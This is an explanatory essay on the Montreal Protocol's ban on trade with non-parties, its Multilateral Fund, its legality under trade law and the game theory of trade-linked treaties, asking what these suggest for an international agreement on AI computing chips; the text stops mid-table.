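# The Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-members as a model for AI compute agreements

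## The ozone treaty, AI compute and the question of who is excluded

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every country has joined it. It bans members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and since 1990 richer members have paid poorer members' extra costs of complying. Scott Barrett, a Columbia University economist who studies cooperation between states, thinks this combination of trade penalties and payments has lessons for other treaties. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he contrasts it with the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate, which has no trade penalty and in his view gives countries too little reason to do their part.

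Some of the same reasoning may apply to artificial intelligence. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes enormous computing power, so a government worried about those systems can try to control who gets the chips. The United States does this by restricting what firms may sell to China. Members of an agreement modeled on the ozone treaty would instead trade chips with one another and refuse them to every state that stayed out, and China could end its exclusion by joining. Whether such an agreement would attract members depends partly on why countries joined the ozone treaty, and people who know that treaty well disagree about the reasons.

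### CFCs and the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. About 90% of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where it shields the ground from the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928 to replace more hazardous refrigerants. By the middle of the century, CFCs were widely used in air conditioners, plastics manufacturing and aerosols such as hairspray, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

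CFCs are so stable that little in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. According to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, winds circling Antarctica trap very cold air, clouds form in that air, and the chlorine (with bromine from related chemicals) interacts with the cloud particles in ways that lead to ozone destruction. A chlorine atom survives the reaction and can destroy more ozone, so small quantities do a great deal of damage.

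Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, and in 1985 they reported the "ozone hole", a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica that recurs each spring. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. According to NOAA, this leads to more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems, and harms farming and life on land and in the sea.

CFCs do almost the same harm wherever they are released, because they last for decades and mix through the whole atmosphere. The worst ozone loss is over Antarctica, where hardly any are released. This mattered politically because every country gained when any country cut back.

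### Free riding and leakage

Each country could also benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. A country with 2% of the world's CFC use that stopped alone would pay the whole cost of switching to substitutes and remove only 2% of the problem. If it carried on while everyone else stopped, it would get nearly all the protection and keep its cheap refrigerators. The United States, with about a third of world production and consumption, had more to gain from acting alone than most countries, but two thirds of the problem would have remained.

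Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. If neighbours pool their money to put a light in a dark lane, the light also benefits a household that paid nothing. A household that expects the others to pay therefore has a reason not to contribute, and if enough households hold back, the light is never installed.

Leakage happens when a restricted activity moves to places that do not restrict it. If a council starts charging for parking on one street, for example, drivers park on the next street instead. The first street empties, but the town has as many parked cars as before. With CFCs, the worry was that producers would build factories in countries outside the treaty and ship the chemicals, or refrigerators containing them, to customers in member countries.

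A free rider may carry on as before, whereas leakage occurs when outsiders increase the harmful activity because others are reducing it. Leakage also makes free riding more profitable, since the outsider gains new business as well as free protection. A trade ban works against both by closing members' markets to the outsider's goods and cutting the outsider off from members' supplies.

### The treaty from 1985 to 2026

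- March 1985: governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework that committed them to cooperate on research and on future measures. It required no cuts.
- September 1987: governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on some CFCs and on halons, a related group of chemicals that contain bromine. Only about two dozen countries joined at first. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and developing countries had a grace period in which, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes, they could increase their use before taking on commitments.
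- June 1990: at a meeting in London the parties (the states that have agreed to be bound) amended the protocol. They promised to meet developing countries' agreed extra costs through what became the Multilateral Fund, and to pass on the best available substitutes and technology. The amendment took effect in 1992.
- 2009: membership of the protocol became universal. Permitted production of CFCs and halons ended in January 2010, with a few very small exemptions.
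- October 2016: in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty. Industry had adopted these as replacements for CFCs. They leave ozone alone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Joining the protocol does not commit a country to later amendments. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by mid-November 2026. The 22 that had not include Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

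By most measures, the treaty is working well. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali again and agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected a return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather, and a NASA ozone scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals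 were still at their 2000 level.

Universal membership has not meant perfect compliance. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, eight years after the ban on it, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production and use in China. At the 2026 meeting the parties failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade. The rules also leave a gap, because manufacturers may still use ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other chemicals. This exemption assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are now holding back the recovery.

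### Compute and export controls

In the AI industry, compute means the computing power that developers use to train models and to run them. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge quantities of data, then run the finished model to answer questions and do tasks. For the largest models, they do both on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. These chips are physical goods, and few firms can make the best ones, so governments can restrict trade in them more easily than trade in software or ideas. CFCs were somewhat similar. By one count that the Stimson Center cites, only 15 manufacturers made ozone-depleting substances when the alarm was first raised.

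Governments usually restrict chip sales through export controls, which are national rules that ban selling listed goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. A government can impose these controls without the agreement of any other, including the buyer's, and they do not limit what firms do with the same goods at home.

A compute agreement would instead be a treaty in which several governments accept limits or supervision on their own AI computing. It would face both of the problems above. If the members capped the compute that any developer could use to train a single model, a government outside would share in any safety the cap provided, and developers could move their data centres to its territory. The agreement would also face a difficulty that the ozone negotiators did not. A country that stayed outside the ozone treaty kept its cheap refrigerators but gained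 no military advantage from them, whereas a country outside a compute agreement might pull ahead in a technology with military uses. That possibility makes staying out more tempting and makes members more nervous about any country that does.

### Exclusion by membership and exclusion by name

The ozone treaty's trade ban and an export control both deny goods to somebody, but they differ in how the denial ends. The treaty uses exclusion by membership, which denies trade to any state outside the agreement until that state joins or complies. An export control uses exclusion by name, which denies trade to listed countries or firms because of who they are, and they can't end it by joining an agreement.

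If a state is excluded because it hasn't joined an agreement, it can get the goods by joining, so the more it needs them, the stronger its reason to join. A state that a government has put on a list has no agreement to join, though it can look for other sellers, smuggle, build up its own industry or bargain with that government. Exclusion by membership also affects fewer states as more of them join. Every country has belonged to the original Montreal Protocol since 2009, so the ban on trade with non-members of that protocol no longer excludes anyone.

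The two cases also differ in what the excluding side gives up. Governments that refused to sell CFCs to non-members were phasing out CFCs at home, while a government that denies chips to a named rival usually wants its own firms to have more of them.

The line between excluding non-members and excluding states by name can blur in practice. Governments could draft membership conditions that one particular state cannot meet, or give existing members a vote on each applicant, and the result would in effect be exclusion by name. A government might also tell a listed country exactly what it would have to change to come off the list. If the country believed the promise, the list would start to work like a membership rule. A practical test is whether the excluded state can end its exclusion on its own by doing something the rule specifies in advance.

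### What "equal terms" could mean

An offer to let China join a compute agreement "on equal terms" could mean the same duties, the same access to goods or the same say in decisions. The ozone treaty handles each differently.

Duties under the ozone treaty vary by country. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person when the protocol took effect for them count as Article 5 parties and get later deadlines. The Kigali Amendment divides countries more finely, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out. Limits on HFCs began in 2019 for richer countries, most of which must cut them by 85% by 2036. One group of Article 5 parties started in 2024 and has until 2045 to cut by 80%. Another starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to cut by 85%. The UN Environment Programme calls this approach "equal but differentiated responsibilities", meaning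 that every country has binding, measurable commitments with set dates, but the dates vary.

In a compute agreement, "the same duties" would be ambiguous even if every government accepted an identical rule, because negotiators could call rules with different effects equal. Freezing each country's stock of chips at its present level would keep the leader ahead, while a single ceiling set above the leader's present stock would let the others catch up.

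Access means buying on the same terms as other members. A country that joined the ozone treaty escaped the ban on trade with non-members, even if its deadlines were later than its suppliers'. For chips, equal access would mean a Chinese buyer could order whatever an American buyer can. Washington would probably find this the hardest of the three to concede, since its current controls exist to prevent it.

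The committee that runs the Multilateral Fund has seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from the other parties. A decision needs two thirds of the votes overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can push one through alone. China, an Article 5 party, therefore joined the ozone treaty with lighter duties than the rich countries and a share in running the fund. An AI compute agreement that offered China identical duties, under rules that Washington alone could rewrite, would be a much worse bargain.

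### Why did countries join?

The ozone treaty is attractive as a model because every country joined it, but that does not show that the trade ban was why they joined. The ban, the fund, cheap substitutes, the science and the example of other countries could each have been a major reason. Which reasons mattered most is important because governments can write a trade ban and a fund into a compute agreement, but not a cheap substitute for AI chips.

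Barrett credits the ban with a large part in getting countries to join. As more of them did, the market open to outsiders shrank, until it reached a tipping point beyond which staying out was no longer worthwhile. The Stimson Center also considers the ban a significant incentive, but calls the money and technology promised in London a critical factor in getting more states to sign. Science and publicity came before both incentives. News of the ozone hole broke two years before the protocol, and panels of experts from rich and poor countries continued to assess the evidence afterwards. Governments may also have joined because their neighbours and trading partners had, as they do with many treaties that carry no penalty.

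The argument from substitutes is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the treaty succeeded because of its design. By the late 1980s DuPont, the leading American maker of CFCs, no longer earned large profits from them because the patents had expired, and it stood to make money from replacements. On this view, the treaty succeeded because a powerful industry came to want it. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar argument about climate policy. She sees the fossil fuel industry's hold on politics as the main obstacle and the problem of collective action as secondary.

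Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time, remembers the order of events differently. He told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the protocol until it was signed and thought it had blocked the deal. At an event he hosted in Montreal beforehand, company representatives disclosed almost nothing about alternatives to CFCs. After governments signed, the same companies found they had far more to offer than they had thought. If Andersen is right, the treaty helped produce the cheap substitutes that others treat as a rival explanation for its success.

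Timing makes the causes harder still to separate. The treaty included the ban from 1987 and the promise of money from the 1990 London meeting, so any developing country that joined after that meeting knew about both. India had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and payments had been promised, so its decision alone cannot show which mattered more.

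## What the treaty says: the trade ban and the fund

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol contains the trade ban, and Article 10 contains the fund. Governments agreed on the ban in 1987. At a 1990 meeting in London, they made it stricter and promised money to developing countries, which the original text had not done. A developing country still outside the treaty in 1993 therefore faced a stricter ban than the one agreed in 1987, but it also had an offer of money.

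### The ban on chemicals and products

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* reproduces the 1987 wording. Paragraph 1 gave each party a year from the treaty's entry into force, until January 1990, to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties. After that, a CFC factory in a country outside the treaty could not legally sell to any member.

The export ban in paragraph 2 took effect three years later, in January 1993. At first it barred only Article 5 parties, the developing countries with low consumption, from exporting controlled substances to non-parties. Rich countries, which made most of the world's CFCs, could still supply non-parties. The parties removed this distinction in amendments agreed in London and Copenhagen, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The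 current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* as amended, requires every party to ban these exports, so a non-party stands to lose its suppliers as well as its customers.

A ban on the chemicals alone would have been easy to get around. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) does not count a chemical already inside a manufactured product as a controlled substance, so the rules cover a cylinder of CFC-12 but not the CFC-12 in a refrigerator's cooling circuit. A non-party could have put its CFCs into refrigerators and sold those to parties. Paragraph 3 therefore required the parties to list products containing the chemicals, and to stop importing those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect.

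The list took effect in May 1992. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols except medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and prepolymers, which are ingredients for plastics. A party that formally objected to the list did not have to apply it. The product ban applied only to imports, so members could still sell refrigerators to a country outside the treaty, although that country would then have trouble buying the refrigerant to service them. The parties never drew up product lists for chemicals they added to the treaty later. By then the main producers had joined, and the deadlines for ending use of those chemicals would have arrived before any product ban could start.

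Paragraph 4 went further, giving the parties five years to decide whether they could restrict imports from non-parties of goods made with CFCs but containing none when finished. Manufacturers in the 1980s made a huge range of such goods, from electronics cleaned with CFC solvents to flash-frozen food. In 1993 the parties' Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, advised against the restriction. Laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, at great expense, but CFC solvents left no traces on electronics. The parties accepted the advice at their meeting in Bangkok that year. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, they found the measure not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep reviewing it.

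Electronics exporters could not know in 1987 that this would happen, so for six years they had to plan for a ban that might cover everything they made with CFCs. A compute agreement would have the same difficulty with AI services, because finished software contains no evidence of which chips ran the model that wrote it.

The rules on technology are weaker. Paragraph 5 requires parties only to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and the current version adds that they should do so as far as practicable. Paragraph 6 bars governments from offering new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce controlled substances. An engineering firm could still sell a CFC plant to a non-party without such support if its government failed to dissuade it. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying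 the chemicals and for developing alternatives, so governments could still help non-parties give up CFCs.

### Outsiders that comply and members that count as outsiders

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets members trade with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the parties finds that the state fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4 itself. The state must therefore refuse to trade with other non-parties. It must also submit the same data as a member. In 1987 this exemption covered only imports from the state, and the parties later extended it to members' exports to the state.

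The parties have used paragraph 8 several times, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* shows. They applied it to Colombia in 1992. Later cases mostly involved countries that belonged to the protocol but had not ratified the 1999 Beijing Amendment. These included Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan in 2005, and Bahrain, Bolivia and Kenya in 2012.

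This exemption brings the ban close to passing the test for exclusion by membership. A non-member that meets the limits still needs other governments to agree that it has met them, so those governments keep some discretion. It also gets less than a member, since it has no vote and cannot draw on the fund.

Paragraph 9, by contrast, treats some members as non-members. For each chemical, a "state not party" includes any state that has not agreed to the controls on it. A country could therefore be a member for CFC-12 and a non-member for methyl chloroform, a solvent that the London Amendment added.

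The parties can change their commitments in two ways. They can use an "adjustment" to speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every party six months after they adopt it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Without paragraph 9, a government could have joined in 1990, ignored every later amendment and kept full trading rights. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. More than half of the members therefore counted as non-members for the chemicals that Copenhagen had brought under the trade ban.

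### How the treaty counts consumption

The protocol limits what each country produces and also what it consumes. Nobody could measure consumption by counting every spray can, so the treaty calculates it from figures that governments can collect at factories and borders:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Chemicals differ in how much ozone they destroy, so the parties first multiply each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, the amount of ozone it destroys relative to the same weight of CFC-11. The value is 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113.

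Suppose a country makes 60 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113. Its production is 60 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 100 weighted tonnes. If it imports 20 weighted tonnes and exports 50, its consumption is 100 + 20 − 50 = 70, which is within a limit of 80.

Now suppose that 30 of the 50 exported tonnes go to a country outside the treaty. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, countries have not been able to deduct exports to non-parties since January 1993. The exporter may subtract only the 20 tonnes it sold to members, so its consumption becomes 100 + 20 − 20 = 100, which is 20 tonnes over its limit, even though it used no more at home. It must cut its own use, find other buyers or persuade its customer to join. In the original treaty, this rule was the main pressure on rich exporters, whom the 1987 export ban did not cover. The OECD describes it as a way to get exporting countries to recruit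 their customers.

Limiting only production would have favored countries that already had factories, because no other country could have built any and importers would have had to compete for a shrinking supply. If the treaty had limited only consumption, producers could have made as much as they liked for export. The United States and the European Community had disagreed for years about what to control, and negotiators agreed to limit both production and consumption so that no region would gain a commercial advantage.

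The five main CFCs share a single weighted limit, so a country could start with whichever was easiest to replace and leave the harder ones until later. The 1987 target was to halve the weighted total from 1986 levels by 1998. Within five years the parties had replaced that target with a complete phase-out in rich countries by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses.

### The minimum participation clause

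A trade ban among a few small countries would have cost outsiders little. The negotiators guarded against this with a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough states have joined. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Otherwise, it would enter into force 90 days after ratifications reached both thresholds.

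Eleven ratifications is a low requirement for a global treaty, but the ratifying countries also had to account for two thirds of consumption, which was harder to meet. In 1986 the United States consumed 364,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons, the European Community 343,000 and Japan 135,000, according to figures in the OECD review. The United States accounted for about a third of the world total, so without it nearly every other sizeable consumer would have had to ratify. If all three ratified, the treaty could take effect without any developing country. China consumed 46,600 tonnes that year and India only 2,390.

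The clause ensured that the biggest markets would have joined before the ban began. It also protected the early ratifiers, who took on no duties until their main competitors had also ratified. Later amendments set an easier condition, usually 20 ratifications with no minimum share of consumption.

### Extending the ban to HCFCs and HFCs

The parties have brought new groups of chemicals under Article 4 as they added them to the treaty, though not always quickly.

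| Chemicals | Ban on trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | Imports from January 1990, exports from January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 |
| HBFCs (hydrobromofluorocarbons) | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide | Within a year of the 1997 amendment taking effect |
| HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) | January 2004 |
| HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) | January 2033 |

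The trade ban took a long time to cover HCFCs because industry was using them to replace CFCs, especially in refrigeration. HCFCs do at most about a ninth as much damage to ozone as the same weight of CFC-11, since most of what escapes breaks down in the lower atmosphere. A trade ban might have pushed countries back towards more harmful chemicals. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/20* of 1993, the parties asked their experts to study the feasibility and implications of extending the ban to HCFCs and methyl bromide. The trade ban on HCFCs began more than ten years later.

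For HFCs, the parties built a delay into the trade ban from the outset. The text of the 2016 deal, in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), sets separate conditions for the trade rules to take effect. The limits on HFCs needed 20 ratifications and took effect in 2019. The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment needed 70 ratifications, and 176 parties have now ratified, so it will begin on the set date of 1 January 2033.

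In mid-November 2026, 22 parties were still outside the amendment, down from 25 in July. Of these, allAfrica lists five in Africa: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. Ten are in Asia and the Middle East: Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Yemen, the State of Palestine, Afghanistan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Myanmar and Timor-Leste. The others are Jamaica, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, Suriname and Guyana, in or bordering the Caribbean, and Ukraine and Monaco in Europe. Several are at war or recovering from one, and none is among the world's large economies.

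The Kigali Amendment weakens the case that the trade ban is why so many countries joined the ozone treaty. Almost nine tenths of the parties ratified the amendment at least six years before its ban could affect them. Governments knew from the start that the ban was coming, so a country that expected to import HFCs in 2033 had a reason to join eventually, but the trade rules gave it no reason to join early. Financial help gave developing countries that reason, because they become eligible for help with HFCs when they ratify.

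### Later deadlines for developing countries

Under the original treaty, Article 5 parties could delay each of their obligations by ten years. They therefore did not have to freeze consumption of the main CFCs until 1999 or end it until 2010, whereas rich countries had to end theirs by the end of 1995. Many Article 5 parties increased their consumption in the meantime. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95% in China and 193% in India, while it fell by 88% in the European Union.

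Negotiators accepted this growth because developing countries started from so little, but tried to keep it from leading to new factories. Producers in rich countries could exceed their limits by 10% of their 1986 output, later 15%, if the extra met the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. A developing country that could still buy CFCs from abroad had less reason to build a plant. The allowance for CFCs ended in 2010.

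Article 5 status, which gives developing countries lighter duties, depends on consumption per person, so a country can lose it. South Korea joined as a developing country, lost the status because it consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person, and regained it in 1994 when consumption fell. It agreed to the other parties' request not to draw on the fund. This kind of rule ties lighter duties to a number that anyone can check, so no committee has to decide which countries count as poor.

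The grace period was a mixed benefit. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The OECD reports that this helped to persuade China to bring its phase-out forward from 2010 to 2005. By 1995, 46 of the 60 Article 5 countries with approved national programmes had committed to finishing early. In 1997 African governments complained that they were becoming a market for used refrigerators that would tie them to obsolete chemicals. Smugglers also benefited, because some countries could still legally make and buy CFCs, and illegal shipments were easier to hide among the legal ones.

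### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra costs the treaty causes. If a factory has to replace its foam-blowing machines to stop using CFCs, for example, the fund can pay for the conversion, but not for an expansion the owner would have made anyway. It also covers training, technical advice and national plans for identifying where each country uses the chemicals and how it will stop. Foreign-owned firms are not eligible. Under a rule added at Kigali, the fund will not pay any part of a cost that a country has chosen to cover from another source.

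This help is close to a condition of Article 5 parties' own commitments, because the treaty recognises that their capacity to comply will depend on whether the money and technology arrive. Rich countries promised to supply the technology on "fair and most favourable conditions", which was less than the preferential, non-commercial terms developing countries had wanted.

Countries outside Article 5 pay into the fund in proportion to their assessed shares of the United Nations budget. A donor may spend up to a fifth of its contribution directly on projects in a developing country. Russia and other former communist countries with high consumption were not entitled to the fund's help but struggled to pay for their own phase-outs. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, supported many of them.

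The World Bank and three UN agencies help countries prepare and carry out projects, which the fund's executive committee approves. Neither richer nor developing countries can outvote the other group on the committee. The two groups take turns chairing it and vote only if they cannot reach consensus. The protocol's wider meetings also rely heavily on consensus. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the secretariat's head warned delegates in July 2026 that a contested seat on a different committee might force the first vote in the treaty's history.

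Donors set the fund's first budget at $160 million for 1991–1993, then raised it by half, adding $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Donors later agreed on $510 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999, which brought the nine-year total to $1.29 billion. By 1997 the fund had allocated only about $500 million.

Projects under way in 1997 cost about $5,000 to $8,000 for each weighted tonne of annual use they would eliminate. Developing countries were still using around 200,000 tonnes a year, so ending all of it at those prices would have cost $1 billion to $1.6 billion, a modest amount for the dozens of governments paying.

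The payments also created some bad incentives. The OECD found that some countries rushed to acquire capacity to produce the chemicals in order to claim more compensation for closing it. And once donors had agreed to pay for compliance, every proposal to tighten the schedule also became a negotiation about money. A compute fund that paid governments to give up data centres would encourage a similar rush to acquire them, unless it based payments on the data centres each country had before talks began.

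In the latest budget, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, between 41% and 57% of what the treaty's own experts said was needed. The experts estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless describes the package as adequate.

The experts' method may explain some of the difference. They calculated needs from each country's official baseline rather than its actual consumption, which may be lower. They also assumed that every party would ratify Kigali by the end of 2029 and so qualify for money, which one of them conceded in July might be too optimistic. But they warned that countries with low consumption would get too little even under their formula, because fixed costs and training would use up most of their grants. By October 2026 the fund had approved $174.5 million for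 the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Members that break the rules

Members that miss their targets are treated much more leniently under the treaty than countries that stay out. When a party falls behind, a committee of ten parties looks into the case, but it can only recommend what to do. The full meeting of the parties can then suggest sources of funding, issue a caution or arguably suspend the country's rights. Countries often report themselves. In 1997 the meeting dealt with breaches by Russia, Latvia and Lithuania, and concluded mainly that international donors should look favourably on helping them.

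At the same meeting, the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade in controlled substances with members that failed to set up import and export licensing. They adopted a narrower penalty, under which a party that keeps making a chemical after its deadline may not export used or recycled stocks of it. The officials who designed this system thought that a country on trial would become defensive, and that most breaches came from a lack of money or administrative capacity.

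That was a reasonable view of refrigerants in the 1990s. It may not apply to AI, where a government could have strong military reasons to cheat. A compute agreement that copied Article 4 and this compliance procedure would heavily penalise states that stayed out, but do little to a state that joined and secretly broke the limits.

### Was the ban legal under trade law?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a 1947 treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Its most-favoured-nation rule requires a member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats the same goods from anywhere else. Another rule forbids bans on imports and exports, with limited exceptions. On its face, Article 4 breaches both. CFC-12 is chemically identical whether or not its maker's government has ratified the protocol, yet protocol members had to refuse it from countries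 that had not. A WTO member outside the protocol could have complained that this violated its rights.

Defenders of the ban rely on the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT. One permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Another permits measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. Neither exception covers arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same position, or disguised protectionism.

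The OECD sets out how the ban might meet these conditions. The ozone layer is an exhaustible resource, and its loss harms health. Members were phasing out the same chemicals at home on the advice of international scientific panels. So many governments had joined that a WTO tribunal might presume the measures were needed. Under paragraph 8, a non-party that complies can trade, so the ban does not discriminate on the basis of treaty membership as such.

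A complaint would have had the best chance if it disputed that the ban was "necessary". Earlier GATT panels had held that a measure was not necessary if the country could reasonably have used an alternative that broke fewer trade rules. A complainant might have argued that the fund was such an alternative, since paying countries to join restricts no trade. The parties could have answered that they needed the ban to stop production moving abroad while other countries decided whether to join.

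No tribunal had ruled on any of this by 1997, because nobody had brought a case. Few countries were in a position to, since only 24 states remained outside the protocol, with about 120 million people in total and no significant production. Canada, Mexico and the United States had also agreed in their own trade pact that the protocol's dispute procedures would take precedence. The argument that the ban was lawful is a good one, but it succeeded partly because nobody had a reason to test it.

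Only part of this defence would apply to chips. Computing power is not a natural resource, so members would have to show that their ban was necessary to protect life, or rely on another exception, such as the one for national security. They would have a stronger case if they limited their own computing and traded with any outsider that did the same.

The HFC ban may yet produce a real case. If Ukraine, Qatar or Jamaica, all WTO members, still hasn't ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2033, the parties will have to stop trading HFCs with that country unless it qualifies under paragraph 8. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, so the parties would have to justify the ban by the harm the gases do to the climate.

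## Game theory: when a trade ban makes joining pay

Article 4 cuts trade with countries outside the treaty. Whether this persuades a country to join depends on how much the lost trade is worth to it, how much it saves by not complying, and how many of its trading partners have already joined. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, combines these factors in a single calculation.

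Barrett published the basic argument in 1997. According to the summary in *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017), a trade ban can help identical countries cooperate fully if it is combined with a minimum participation clause. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a later version simple enough to work through by hand.

### The game without a ban

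Suppose that N identical countries each decide whether to contribute to a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. The ozone layer is an example. Each contribution gives every country a benefit of β, including the country that made it. A country that does not contribute keeps α, which is what contributing would have cost. If k other countries contribute, its payoffs are:

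contributing: β(k + 1)

not contributing: α + βk

A country does better by α − β if it doesn't contribute. This advantage doesn't depend on k, so it is the same whatever the other countries do. Barrett and Dannenberg assume that α is greater than β, so no country gains by contributing alone, but less than βN, so all of them gain if everyone contributes.

With N = 5, α = 5 and β = 2, each country gets 5 if nobody contributes and 10 if everybody does. But if four contribute and the fifth does not, the fifth gets 13. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each country does better by not contributing, yet they all end up worse off than if they had all contributed.

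A treaty without penalties improves on this only slightly. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a review of the economics of climate agreements, reports that at most three countries join in a standard version of the model. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) explains why such treaties stay small. Each new member raises the effort required of every member, because members now take account of the damage to one more country. The reward for leaving grows, and a country that leaves still benefits from most of the others' cuts. Nordhaus estimates that countries acting alone would set a carbon price only about 12% as high as the efficient one, since each counts only the harm to itself.

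A treaty can also attract more members without trade penalties. Harstad finds that more countries may join if members can choose how long the agreement lasts. A small group of members prefers a short agreement, hoping that others will join the next one. But short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has invested can expect a tighter limit in the next round. Outsiders suffer from the lower investment too, so staying out becomes less attractive.

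### Adding the ban

Now suppose that countries make trade depend on membership. When two countries trade freely, each earns b from it. When they put tariffs on each other's goods, each earns only c. Members contribute to the public good and put tariffs on outsiders, who do not contribute and put tariffs on members in return. Outsiders trade freely among themselves. The same calculation works for a complete ban, with c as whatever is left when trade stops.

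If k other countries have joined, a country's payoffs become:

joining: β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − 1 − k)

staying out: α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + ck

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from joining:

(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β)

The last part, α − β, is the old advantage of not contributing. The first part is the effect on trade, and it grows by 2(b − c) each time another country joins. The factor is 2 because each new member is a trading partner that the country gains by joining and loses by staying out. Joining is therefore a strategic complement, meaning that it becomes more attractive to each country as more of the others join.

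A country has the most to gain from joining when all N − 1 others have already joined. Even then, joining pays only if

(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β

If free trade with everyone is worth less than this, the ban fails and the game is still a prisoners' dilemma. If it is worth more, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what most of the others do. There are then two stable outcomes, one with every country in the treaty and one with none. The tipping point between them, measured in other countries that have joined, is

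(N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

Barrett and Dannenberg use the numbers above, with c = 0 and two values of b. When trade with each partner is worth 3, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5. When it is worth 1, the tipping point is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. Since the number of countries must be whole, a country gains by joining once three others have joined in the first case and four in the second.

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
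|---|---|---|---|---|---|
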